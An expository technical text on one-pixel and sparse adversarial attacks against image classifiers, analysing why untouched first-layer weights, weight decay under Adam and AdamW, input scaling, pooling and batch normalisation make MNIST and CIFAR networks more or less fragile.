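Studies differ in what they count as one change to a colour image. Cinà and colleagues count red, green and blue values separately, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and recolouring one pixel can count as three changes. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) offers separate modes for single values, whole pixels and groups of pixels. Other studies fix a number of pixels in advance and report the share of images the classifier still gets right.

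According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), Sparse-PGD was the strongest gradient method before late 2026 for attacks that change a fixed number of pixels. It uses the gradient to choose both the pixels and their colours, and it accepts every step, even one that weakens the attack. Its main rival, Sparse-RS, uses no gradient. It swaps some of the chosen pixels for random others with random extreme colours, and keeps the swap only if it moves the network closer to a mistake.

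Neither is always better, because the gradient poorly predicts the effect of changing a whole pixel. It describes the effect of a slight change, while switching a pixel from black to white is the largest change possible. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that the gradient's prediction for an added pixel had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.28 with the true effect on nine CIFAR-10 networks, and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet networks. Relying on one search can therefore be misleading. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained against Sparse-PGD, that search left 75% to 84% of the images unbroken, while Sparse-RS left 35% to 61%.

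The same study combines gradients with random search in a method called Gradient-guided Random Search. The gradient makes some pixel swaps more likely than others and sets the new pixel's colour, but the search keeps a swap only if running the network confirms that it helps. Researchers previously ran Sparse-RS and two variants of Sparse-PGD and counted an image as broken if any of the three succeeded. In 17 of 18 tests, the new search beat those three attacks combined or came within one percentage point of them, using less than half of their combined maximum computation. Without the confirmation step, the share of images left unbroken rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

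### Vision transformers and the 2026 review

One of the networks in those tests is an XCiT, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how to combine information from all of them. It had already been trained to resist altered images. When Sparse-PGD could change 50 of the roughly 50,000 pixels in each ImageNet picture, the XCiT classified only 30.5% of the pictures correctly. Pictures it misclassified before any change also count as errors. A transformer can therefore be vulnerable to 50 well-chosen pixel changes, but this result doesn't measure how it reacts to a single one.

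There is very little evidence on whether cutting an image into patches protects against a one-pixel change. In October 2026, Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies from the period up to February of that year and found that none had measured this. Patches might help, since the pixel enters the network mixed with the rest of its patch, but they treat this as an untested guess. Nearly all the studies used convolutional networks, mostly on small images, and only four used a wide range of data. The studies also differ so much in images, networks and search settings that Morshed and colleagues advise against ranking the methods by their published success rates.

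They consider the one-pixel change useful for diagnosis but a limited practical threat. Someone who can edit the image file can set a pixel exactly, but the effect will often disappear when the picture passes through a camera, resizing or compression.

There is a similar gap in the evidence on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Morshed and colleagues found virtually no standardised one-pixel measurements on the image encoders of these models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) fooled several of them with altered images, using only the gradient of the image encoder. This shows a general weakness to altered images, but doesn't measure how often changing a single pixel would succeed.

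## Weights that training never touches

The training rule partly explains why changing one of the 67 never-lit pixels, which are black in every training image, can do damage. In a fully connected network, as described earlier, a step of gradient descent on one image changes the weight $w_{ji}$ from pixel $i$ to first-layer unit $j$ in proportion to $x_i\, g_j$, the pixel's brightness times the unit's error signal. If $x_i$ is 0 in every training image, the change is 0 at every step, however large the error signal, so the weight keeps its random initial value.

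In a first layer of 800 units, this applies to 67 × 800 = 53,600 weights, or 8.5% of the layer. You could overwrite all of them after training, and the network would still give the same answer on every training image. Its test score would hardly change, because only two of the 67 pixels are ever nonblack in the test set. This holds only if black enters the network as exactly 0, which input scaling can change, and if each pixel has its own weights, which is not the case in a convolutional first layer.

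If pixel $i$ was off in every training image, setting it to brightness $v$ changes the weighted sum of each hidden unit $j$ by $v\,w_{ji}$. The weights $w_{ji}$ still have their random starting values, so the pixel adds a random vector to these sums. The later layers were never trained to ignore that vector. Whether it changes the answer depends on the size of its effect relative to the margin.

### One pixel and all 67

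The size is easy to estimate for a small two-class network, say one that separates threes from eights. It has 784 inputs, $m$ hidden ReLU units and one output,

$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x),$$

and it answers "3" if the output is positive and "8" if it is negative. Let each output weight $u_j$ be $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ at random, and draw the starting first-layer weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/784. A typical starting weight is then about 1/28, or 0.036. Suppose that half the units are active on a given image, meaning that their weighted sums are positive. Only these pass a small change on to the output.

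Turning a never-lit pixel white changes the output by the sum of $u_j w_{ji}$ over the $m/2$ active units. Each term has a random sign and a variance of $\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{784}$, so the sum has a variance of

$$\frac{m}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{784} = \frac{1}{1568},$$

and a standard deviation of about 0.025. The number of units cancels out, so a wider network is neither safer nor more fragile in this respect. (The calculation ignores units that the pixel switches on or off. There are few of them, because at the start of training a unit's weighted sum on a typical digit is about nine times as large as the change.)

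An output of 0.025 corresponds to a probability of 50.6% for the chosen class. A typical never-lit pixel can therefore change the answer only if the network was almost undecided. Choosing the most damaging of the 67 pixels raises the effect to only about 0.06.

Changing all 67 pixels together has a larger effect. If you could shift each one by a full unit of brightness in whichever direction helps, their effects would add up instead of partly cancelling. The average absolute effect of one pixel is $0.025 \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.020$, so the total for 67 pixels is about 1.35. That is enough to overturn an answer to which the classifier gave a probability of up to 79%. But a black pixel can only become brighter, so a valid image can use only the half of the pixels for which brightening helps, and the total drops to about 0.67.

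In a network with ten outputs, the lead of one class over another depends on two sets of output weights. This multiplies the effects by $\sqrt{2}$, to 0.036 for one pixel and 1.9 for all 67 with free signs. A digit with a margin of 2.7 would keep its class in both cases.

One never-lit pixel should therefore flip the answer only in unusual circumstances, such as when the margin is tiny, the pixel is far outside the legal range, or the starting weights are too large. With the original weights, overcoming a margin of 2.7 would take a brightness of about 75. If the weights started with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 1/28, a single white pixel would move the lead by about 1. In most real networks, training also changes the output weights, which can enlarge the effect, but it enlarges the margins too.

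Trencseni's out-of-range experiment probably has little to do with untouched weights. On average, fewer than two of the 20 randomly placed pixels land on a position that is never lit in training, and so few pixels can hardly account for a fall in accuracy to 50%.

### Directions in which no training image varies

Training can leave part of the random starting weights unchanged even for pixels that vary in the training images. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness. Their weights to a given unit then receive the same update at every step, so the difference between the weights keeps its random starting value. Brightening one pixel while darkening the other therefore changes the unit's weighted sum by a random amount, just as lighting a never-lit pixel does. This is an off-data direction that doesn't line up with any single pixel. In general, every update to a unit's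 weights is a multiple of a training image, so training can move the weights only in directions that are combinations of training images.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out the consequences for the kind of two-class network described above. They build on an observation by Shamir and colleagues that the boundary between classes runs very close to the training data. They mainly assume that all training images lie in a flat subspace of the $d$-dimensional image space, leaving $\ell$ off-data directions at right angles to it. They also assume that gradient descent trains only the first layer, with the output weights fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Because rotation doesn't change the normal distribution of the starting weights, they can rotate the whole problem until the off-data directions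 line up with individual pixels, which reduces the general case to the case of never-lit pixels.

They first prove a lower bound on the gradient of the output with respect to the image. Let $x_0$ be any image in the data subspace, and let $k$ of the $m$ units be active on it. With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the off-data part of the gradient has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}} .$$

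The off-data part of the gradient is the sum of the untouched weights of the $k$ active units, each multiplied by $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Its $\ell$ components are independent random numbers with variance $k/(md)$, so its squared length is about $k\ell/(md)$. Such a random vector rarely has less than half its expected squared length, which proves the bound. For the 67 MNIST pixels that are never lit, with half the units active, the length is typically about 0.21 and is at least 0.146 with probability 98.5%.

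A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a damaging change exists, so Melamed and colleagues prove separately that one direction can flip the answer on every image in the data subspace. Write $\hat{w}_j$ for the off-data part of unit $j$'s weights. The direction is

$$\sum_{u_j<0} \hat{w}_j \;-\; \sum_{u_j>0} \hat{w}_j .$$

Moving an image this way raises the weighted sums of the units that count against a positive output and lowers those of the units that count towards it. To turn a negative output positive, one moves the other way. The direction depends only on the weights, so the same pattern works on every image, and only its sign and strength have to change. The L2 distance required is at most

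$$8\sqrt{2}\,\lvert N(x_0)\rvert \cdot \frac{m}{k'} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active units that favour the other class.

This result holds with high probability if $\ell \geq 32(m-1)\ln(m^2 d)$. The condition makes the random weight vectors nearly perpendicular, so each unit responds mainly to its own term in the sum. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the condition allows at most three hidden units, and three units already need 567 off-data directions. The 67 never-lit pixels are too few even for two units. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a limitation of their proof technique. Wider networks may well have such directions, but the theorem doesn't prove this for any digit network of ordinary width.

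The bound on the distance is also loose. If every direction were off-data and a quarter of the units were active and favoured the other class, the bound would be 45 times the output. For an output of 1, that is 45, more than the largest possible distance between two images, which is 28. The result is mainly about how fragility grows with the number of pixels.

Untouched weights can make a network quite sensitive to patterns across many pixels without making it sensitive to any one of them. Suppose digits varied in only 32 directions, leaving 752 off-data directions. With half the units active, the off-data gradient would typically have a length of 0.69, three times as large as for the 67 never-lit pixels. Spread over 784 pixels, however, it would again be about 0.025 per pixel. An output of 5 would require a coordinated change with an L2 distance of about 7, to which a single white pixel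 could contribute almost nothing.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If random starting weights cause the sensitivity, starting with smaller ones should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that with a starting standard deviation of $\beta$, the off-data gradient has a length of at most

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{m}}$$

with the same high probability as before. Halving the starting weights halves this bound. With $\beta = 1/(d\sqrt{2})$, it is never more than $1/\sqrt{d}$. For digits this means starting weights of about 0.0009 instead of 0.036, and an off-data gradient of at most 0.036.

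They first tried this on seven points along a straight line in a plane, training both layers rather than only the first. With standard starting weights, the boundary between the classes passed close to the points on either side of the line. Dividing the starting weights by three pushed the boundary much further away. A penalty on large weights had a similar effect.

For a more realistic test, the researchers reduced the MNIST images to the 32 directions in which the digits vary most, leaving no variation in the other 752 (off-data) directions. They trained three-layer networks after dividing the first layer's starting weights by various factors. They then used a gradient search on 200 random images to find the size of change needed to flip the answer. Networks with smaller starting weights withstood larger off-data changes, and also larger changes when the search could move in any direction.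 The size of the starting weights made almost no difference when the search was limited to the 32 data directions, as the theory predicts.

The reduction to 32 dimensions helped, though, because it left no variation in the other directions. In the original images, Melamed and colleagues needed 86 directions to capture 90% of the variance and 153 to capture 95%. Most of the remaining directions have some variation, so training does reach their weights to some extent.

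Weight decay removes the starting weights gradually. Its usual form adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss, which adds $\lambda w$ to each weight's gradient. An unused weight has no other gradient, so each step multiplies it by $1 - \eta\lambda$. Melamed and colleagues show that after $T$ steps the upper bound for standard starting weights becomes

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T \sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}} .$$

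With ordinary settings, weight decay shrinks unused weights slowly. Ten passes through MNIST in batches of 64 take 9,380 steps. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, an unused weight still keeps about 63% of its starting value after those steps ($0.99995^{9380} \approx 0.63$). Bringing the upper bound down to $1/\sqrt{d}$ would take about 74,000 steps, or 78 passes.

Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for networks with many layers but no ReLU, trained to reconstruct signals from incomplete measurements. They find that the reconstruction error falls quickly at first, and that the weights acting outside the data subspace shrink later, after on the order of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. For the digit settings above, $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is 20,000 steps, or 21 passes. If training of a digit network stops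 once its accuracy levels off, it may therefore stop long before weight decay has removed the random weights. In the paper's simulations, networks trained without weight decay, including one with ReLU units, remained much more sensitive to noise.

### What Adam does to an unused weight

The training rule can matter far more than the strength of the decay. Many people train digit networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. It keeps a running average $\hat{m}$ of the weight's recent gradients and another, $\hat{v}$, of their squares, and changes the weight by

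$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-8}.$$

With an L2 penalty in the loss, the gradient of an unused weight is $\lambda w$. Then $\hat{m}$ is about $\lambda w$ and $\hat{v}$ is about $(\lambda w)^2$, so the $\lambda$ cancels and the fraction is close to 1 or −1. Each step moves the weight towards zero by almost the full learning rate, usually 0.001. A weight that starts at 0.036 reaches zero after about 50 steps, rather than the 36 it would take at the full rate, because $\hat{v}$ still includes the larger gradients from earlier and this slows the weight down. A weaker penalty takes the same number of steps, provided $\lambda w$ stays well above $\epsilon$.

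Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, analysed this division from the other end. They showed that an L2 penalty inside Adam shrinks weights with large gradients less than true weight decay would, and they proposed a version called AdamW that applies the decay separately, outside the fraction. In the form given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each AdamW step shrinks every weight by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$. *Subspace Networks* (2025) describes how components outside the main gradient directions decay exponentially under AdamW, but exponential decay can still be slow. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, which the *Guide* gives as typical for language models, 39% of an unused weight is left after 9,380 steps. (Loshchilov and Hutter's original formula doesn't multiply the decay by the learning rate, so the same value of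 $\lambda$ is a much stronger decay there.)

| Training rule | Learning rate | Decay | Unused weight left after 9,380 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent or Adam, no decay | any | 0 | 100% |
| Gradient descent with L2 penalty | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 63% |
| The same, with momentum of 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | about 1% |
| AdamW | 0.001 | 0.1 | 39% |
| Adam with L2 penalty | 0.001 | any usual value | almost none, after about 50 steps |

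Momentum carries 90% of each step over into the next, so the penalty acts about ten times as strongly in the long run. With momentum, too, an L2 penalty and separate weight decay are no longer equivalent, according to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025).

Loshchilov and Hutter note that common programming libraries call the L2 penalty "weight decay". Two people can therefore both report training with Adam and weight decay, even though one network has lost nearly all the random weight on its never-lit pixels and the other has kept much of it. A study of one-pixel changes in fully connected networks should state whether it used an L2 penalty or decoupled weight decay.

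### Untouched weights or surplus dimensions

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, accept that the starting weights matter when training has limited length but deny that they are the main cause of fragility. They rely on Lyu and Li's proof that the weights keep growing if training continues indefinitely on images that the network already classifies correctly. The overall direction of the weights settles on one in which every unit's weights are a combination of training images, with no off-data part. The untouched weights stay the same size while the others grow, so their share of the total shrinks toward zero.

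That is true in the limit, but training approaches the limit extremely slowly. With the logistic loss, an image that the network classifies correctly with an output of size $q$ changes the weights in proportion to $1/(1+e^q)$. This factor is 0.7% at an output of 5 and 0.005% at an output of 10. Doubling the outputs from 5 to 10 would roughly halve the relative effect of the untouched weights, but it takes on the order of 150 times as many steps. Melamed and colleagues likewise observe that training practically stops once the outputs are moderately large.

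Haldar and colleagues instead blame the gap between the number of pixels and the number of independent ways in which the images vary. MNIST images have 784 pixels, but three methods estimate the number of independent ways they vary at 13, 15 and 38. In the mathematical model Haldar and colleagues use, the images form clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. Within a cluster, the images vary in a few directions, apart from some noise. Each cluster also has its own small random shift in all the other directions. These shifts help to tell the clusters apart, so the network learns to use them. An attacker can then fool the network by adding a pattern that imitates the shifts of the other class. As the gap grows, the pattern spreads over more pixels. Haldar and colleagues prove that the L-infinity distance needed to fool the network then falls towards zero, while the L2 distance levels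 off.

The two accounts therefore concern different weights. Melamed and colleagues consider images that contain nothing in the off-data directions, and they attribute the fragility to weights that training never changed. In Haldar and colleagues' account, the images contain a faint signal in those directions, and the fragile weights are learned during training.

Haldar and colleagues also tested the two remedies, but on simulated data from their own model rather than MNIST. They trained some networks with starting weights at a hundredth of the usual size and others with a weight decay of 0.1. Both were slightly more robust than standard networks but about as vulnerable to changes outside the main data directions. In the weight-decay test, 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 reduce an unused starting weight to $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%, of its original value, yet the vulnerability remained. This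 is fairly strong evidence that learned weights are enough to make a network vulnerable when the data has such shifts. The result doesn't carry over to a never-lit pixel, which has no shift to learn from.

### A grey border around the digits

Haldar and colleagues widened the gap on MNIST itself by adding a uniform grey border. A border three pixels wide enlarges the image from 28 by 28 to 34 by 34, or 1,156 pixels, without adding any information or changing the distance between any two digits. They trained convolutional networks with Adam for ten passes, repeated the experiment 30 times, and measured how strong an attack had to be to lower accuracy. The L2 distance needed shrank as the border widened, then levelled off. The networks also became more vulnerable to changes measured in L-infinity, but that comparison is less clean because a larger image gives the attack more pixels to change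 by the same amount.

The border experiment shows that surplus pixels can make a network more fragile, but both explanations predict this. Border pixels are always grey, so their weights do receive updates. In a fully connected first layer, however, the weights from all border pixels to a given unit receive the same update, so the differences between them keep their random starting values. A border of 372 pixels therefore adds 371 off-data directions of the kind Melamed and colleagues study. Much the same happens in the convolutional networks that Haldar and colleagues used, where the filters are followed by 100 fully connected units with separate weights for each position. Repeating the experiment with much smaller starting weights in that layer would help to distinguish between the explanations. If the border then no longer made the network more fragile, untouched weights would be the more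 likely cause.

Haldar and colleagues found the same pattern when they added a grey border to clothing pictures, and a related one with ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches. They scaled the photographs to 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side and trained a ResNet to about 99% accuracy at each size. The number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while the estimated number of independent directions hardly changed. The networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable. Weights tied to individual unused pixels can't explain this, because the photographs had no added border and a ResNet uses the same filters at every position. The photograph experiment is therefore better evidence for the dimension gap than the border experiment.

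### Training that never quite finishes

A later study by the same three researchers and a new co-author, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024), weakens the objection that untouched weights vanish at convergence. The researchers argue that ordinary training doesn't converge in directions where the images vary little. In their example, a classifier can separate most birds from insects by wing length, which varies a lot. But some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so the classifier also needs to detect beaks, a feature that varies much less.

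Gradient descent is slow to learn a feature that varies little across the training data. The directions with large variation limit how big a step can be without overshooting, and a step that small makes little progress in the other directions. For two simple linear models, Haldar and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed grows with the square of the ratio between the two amounts of variation, so a direction with a tenth of the variation takes about 100 times as long. In the digit images, the roughly 200 nearly constant pixels fall between the 67 never-lit pixels, which receive no training, and the pixels in the middle of the image, which receive plenty. The nearly constant pixels receive only a little, so their weights can stay close to their starting values for a long time.

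Researchers trained convolutional networks on unaltered MNIST images for 1,000 passes, far longer than usual. The training loss was close to zero after about ten passes and clean accuracy stayed flat for most of the run, but robustness to L-infinity changes kept rising. It rose faster with a second-order method, which takes longer steps in directions where the loss is flat. Networks trained with that method withstood changes of 0.3 on about 80% of the images, compared with 3.5% in an earlier result for ordinary training. Networks with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the units' values during training, didn't become more robust with more training.

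The rise in robustness is plausible, but its size needs checking with another kind of attack. The study's attack follows the gradient, and after very long training the margins can be so large that the loss and its gradient round to zero. The attack can then fail even though image changes that cause errors still exist. Such a failure is more likely here because the study also reports about 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any training on altered images, where other researchers usually find close to 0%.

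Even if the exact figures are wrong, the argument about slow convergence weakens the case for dismissing the starting weights based on what happens in the limit of endless training. The argument is also in some tension with the earlier theorem, in which fully converged networks are still fragile, although the two studies model the data differently.

When a change is spread over many pixels, untouched weights and faint learned signals probably both contribute to the network's response, but nobody has measured their shares on ordinary MNIST. A single pixel that is black in every training image gives a fully connected network without input scaling no signal to learn, so only the untouched weights can make the network respond when that pixel turns white. Their expected effect is small enough that most digits should keep their class.

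## Why one network holds and another fails

Two networks that classify digits can have the same test score and still react very differently to a white pixel at the edge of the image, because the test images hardly ever contain one. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes how to rebuild the weights of an ordinary fully connected MNIST network so that it becomes extremely sensitive to the pixel in the top left corner. That pixel is black in every test image, so the rebuilt network need not lose any test accuracy.

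Ordinary design choices also affect how strongly a network reacts to a rim pixel. One can calculate how most of these choices change the effect of a single white pixel, but the published measurements used noise spread over many pixels.

### Input scaling

The usual MNIST scaling turns black into −0.42 and white into 2.82, so the weights of never-lit pixels no longer keep their starting values. The weight from a never-lit pixel to first-layer unit $j$ has the gradient $-0.42\,g_j$, where $g_j$ is the unit's error signal. This gradient is the same for all 67 never-lit pixels, so training adds the same amount $c_j$ to each of their weights into unit $j$.

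The unit's bias $b_j$, the constant it adds to its weighted sum, has the gradient $g_j$. Under plain gradient descent, $c_j$ is therefore −0.42 times the change in the bias, $\Delta b_j$. On an ordinary digit, each never-lit pixel adds $(-0.42)\,c_j = 0.18\,\Delta b_j$ to the weighted sum. All 67 together add about $12\,\Delta b_j$, so they act as an extra bias that changes about 12 times as fast as the real one.

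Turning one of these pixels white raises its input by 3.25, which changes the weighted sum by

$$3.25\,(w_{ji}^{\text{start}} + c_j) = 3.25\,w_{ji}^{\text{start}} - 1.38\,\Delta b_j .$$

The random part, $3.25\,w_{ji}^{\text{start}}$, is more than three times as large as without scaling. In a ten-output network with standard starting weights, it typically changes the lead of one class over another by 0.12 instead of 0.036, which is still small compared with a margin of 2.7. The shared part, $-1.38\,\Delta b_j$, is the same whichever of the 67 pixels turns white. It cancels about a tenth of the total learned shift of $13\,\Delta b_j$, or about 3% if the total also includes the roughly 200 nearly constant pixels, which act in much the same way.

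A sweep could test whether the shared part or the random part dominates. A digit that flips at one never-lit pixel should flip at nearly all of them if the shared part dominates, while the flips should be scattered if the random part does.

Scaling also keeps Adam with an L2 penalty from quickly shrinking these weights to zero, because the penalty is now only a small part of each gradient.

In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) took a vision transformer pretrained on captioned pictures and trained it further on pet photographs, using three common sets of scaling constants. When they added random noise to every pixel of the test pictures, accuracy was 76% if the scaling divided by 0.5, 54% if it divided by about 0.27 and 51% if it divided by about 0.23. Accuracy on clean pictures varied much less, from 93% to 90%. A smaller divisor magnifies every change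 to the image before it reaches the first layer. A network can learn smaller weights to compensate, though, and for a transformer pretrained on labelled pictures the choice of constants made a difference of only about one percentage point.

### Convolution and the layer after it

A convolutional network has no untrained first-layer weights, because it applies the same filters at the edge of the image as in the middle, where it trains them on strokes. With 3 by 3 filters, a white dot on black changes each filter's output at nine positions, and each change is one of the filter's nine weights times the dot's brightness. The later layers therefore receive a learned response to the dot rather than a random one. A learned response may be worse, because it can resemble the response to the end of a stroke.

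Without padding (extra pixels added around the image), a pixel in the outermost row contributes to only three positions, and a corner pixel to one. This may partly explain why Nam and Kil found so few vulnerable pixels in the outermost ring.

Untrained weights can reappear in a fully connected layer that follows the filters, because it has separate weights for each position of the feature maps. If the part of the image that feeds into a position is blank in every training image, each filter's output there is constant. When that constant is zero, the fully connected weight attached to it never changes during training, and when it is positive, the weight acts as an extra bias. A white pixel in that part of the image can change the filter's output, and the weight then passes the change on to the fully connected layer's output.

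In practice, few positions are blank throughout training. With two layers of 3 by 3 filters, no padding and one 2 by 2 pooling step, each value that reaches the fully connected layer depends on a 6 by 6 patch of pixels. Only 67 pixels in the whole frame are never lit, and two blank corner patches would need 72, so at least three of the four corners have contained some ink. If Trencseni's network uses no padding and 2 by 2 pooling, its patches are 16 by 16 pixels and all of them overlap the area where digits lie. An untrained position then can't explain why the network misread a "1" after one pixel in the top row turned white. At most, some filter may never have responded at that position in training.

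Averaging each feature map over all positions removes the problem, because the next layer then has one weight per filter. It also dilutes a local change. After two 3 by 3 layers, a dot affects at most 25 of the 576 positions averaged, or about 4%. But averaging protects the network only if the effect stays local. ResNets normally average this way before their last layer, yet Vargas and Su changed a ResNet's answer on a third of CIFAR-10 images. The effects spread over more than a quarter of the last feature map.

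The design of the first layer also matters. *A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) replaced only the first layer of several versions of LeNet-5 with a layer that combines each filter with an opposing filter. All the altered versions tolerated noise on MNIST digits better than the originals.

Larger filters can also help, because a filter that averages over $k$ by $k$ pixels reduces a single dot to $1/k^2$ of its brightness. Kim and colleagues trained ResNets with different filter sizes in the first layer, and those with larger filters were more accurate on noisy pictures. In Nam and Kil's counts, the network with 7 by 7 filters likewise had fewer than half as many vulnerable digits as the one with 3 by 3 filters, although the two networks also had different numbers of layers.

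Their comparison of pretrained transformers is less convincing. They ranked 1,174 models by accuracy before and after adding noise to the pictures. A transformer with 32-pixel patches rose 506 places, while a similar one with 16-pixel patches rose 375. But the two lost almost the same number of percentage points, with the 32-pixel version falling from 74.9% to 58.4% and the 16-pixel version from 79.2% to 62.2%. The 32-pixel version was therefore still less accurate on noisy pictures, even though it rose further in the ranking.

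### Pooling

A pooling layer can output either the largest value in each block of a feature map or the average. If a white rim pixel produces a block with the values 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, max pooling outputs 0.8 and average pooling outputs 0.2. After a second pooling step, max pooling still gives 0.8, while average pooling gives 0.05. A stroke that fills the whole block keeps its full strength under both methods, so averaging weakens an isolated dot relative to a stroke.

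Inside a digit, max pooling can give more protection than average pooling. If a stroke already produces a 0.9 somewhere in the block, a new 0.8 elsewhere in the block doesn't change the output of max pooling, while average pooling passes on a quarter of it. Max pooling gives the least protection on the blank rim.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, nonetheless considers max pooling preferable in almost all cases. Kim and colleagues compared the two by changing only the first pooling layer of a 101-layer ResNet. The table gives test accuracies averaged over five training runs:

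| Photographs | Clean, max | Clean, average | Noisy, max | Noisy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 84.8% | 84.3% | 51.0% | 56.3% |
| 101 kinds of object | 80.6% | 81.2% | 62.1% | 63.7% |
| Aircraft | 71.0% | 69.6% | 39.1% | 49.5% |
| Birds | 67.4% | 66.0% | 29.0% | 32.2% |
| Cars | 83.3% | 82.1% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

Average pooling was better every time on pictures with noise that changed every pixel slightly, but its advantage ranged from ten percentage points to less than one. For noise that turns scattered pixels black or white, Kim and colleagues write that max pooling "tends to amplify these impulses", but they argue this from theory and did not test it.

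Feature-map size also matters. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2022) found that the two kinds of pooling were interchangeable in a ResNet with small feature maps, but that max pooling did worse when the maps were larger.

### Thresholding the input

A network can round every pixel to black or white before processing the image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that this barely affects accuracy on MNIST, because most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white. With a threshold of 0.5, rounding removes any grey below 0.5 from a rim pixel but leaves a white pixel unchanged. Rounding can also magnify a change. If a pixel at the edge of a stroke brightens from 0.49 to 0.51, it jumps from black to white.

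Thresholding therefore helps greatly against small changes to many pixels but hardly at all against large changes to a few. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) report that when each pixel can change only by a limited amount (an L-infinity limit), thresholding does nearly as well as the best defence of the time, a network trained on deliberately altered digits. But *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) describes attacks on a convolutional network that classified black-and-white digits with 99.0% accuracy. The best methods for flipping a limited number of pixels succeeded on nearly all of the 100 digits tried.

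In a thresholded image, each pixel is either black or white, so 784 altered images cover every possible single-pixel change to a digit. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) counted how many pixel flips it took to change the answer of fully connected networks trained to tell even digits from odd ones. Thresholded real digits took many more flips than random black-and-white patterns, and the number grew in proportion to the size of the network's output, or margin. Training thus makes a network more stable around real digits, and a digit's margin roughly indicates how many flips it can withstand.

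### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales a unit's value $h$ using the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of that unit over a batch of training images,

$$\frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}},$$

where $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A learned factor and constant follow. After training, the layer uses stored averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$.

The formula magnifies changes in anything that hardly varied during training, and the effect is worst when a network applies it directly to each input pixel. A pixel that is never lit in training has a mean and variance of zero, so with the common setting $c = 0.00001$ it enters the network as 316 if it turns white. When black, it still enters as 0 at the start of training, so its weights receive no gradient at first. With standard starting weights, a brightness of about 75 is enough to overcome a margin of 2.7, so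 this one pixel could overturn most answers. Dividing every pixel by its own standard deviation before training carries a similar risk for pixels that are almost always black. The effect is much milder in hidden layers, because most units vary a lot from digit to digit.

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained the same designs with and without these layers. Their closest test to a white pixel is impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixel values with extreme ones. On CIFAR-10 they found these accuracies:

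| Network | Clean, without | Clean, with | Impulse noise, without | Impulse noise, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 8 layers | 87.9% | 88.7% | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| VGG, 13 layers | 91.7% | 93.0% | 63.3% | 49.7% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 94.6% | 95.9% | 66.7% | 56.0% |

(The ResNet "without" used specially chosen starting weights to replace most of the normalisation.) In each pair, the network with the higher test score did worse under noise. But among pretrained ImageNet networks, batch normalisation improved accuracy under random noise in several cases, though it always reduced accuracy under deliberately chosen changes. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) also found that networks without normalisation did better under noise but worse under fog and changes of contrast.

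Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) propose in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* that the stored averages cause the weakness because they don't fit altered images. When the researchers computed the averages from the altered images instead, the extra vulnerability disappeared. Changing a single pixel barely shifts these averages, so this explanation probably matters more for changes to the whole image.

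### Dropout, width and averaging several networks

Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step. If black is 0, dropout on hidden units does nothing to the weights of a never-lit pixel, and dropout on the input blackens random pixels, which trains the network to cope with missing ink but not with extra ink. If the inputs are scaled so that black is negative, input dropout also affects the never-lit pixel's weights. When it removes half the inputs, the usual version sets those to 0 and doubles the rest, so a never-lit pixel switches randomly between −0.85 and 0. Its weights then add noise during training, and gradient descent tends to shrink them.

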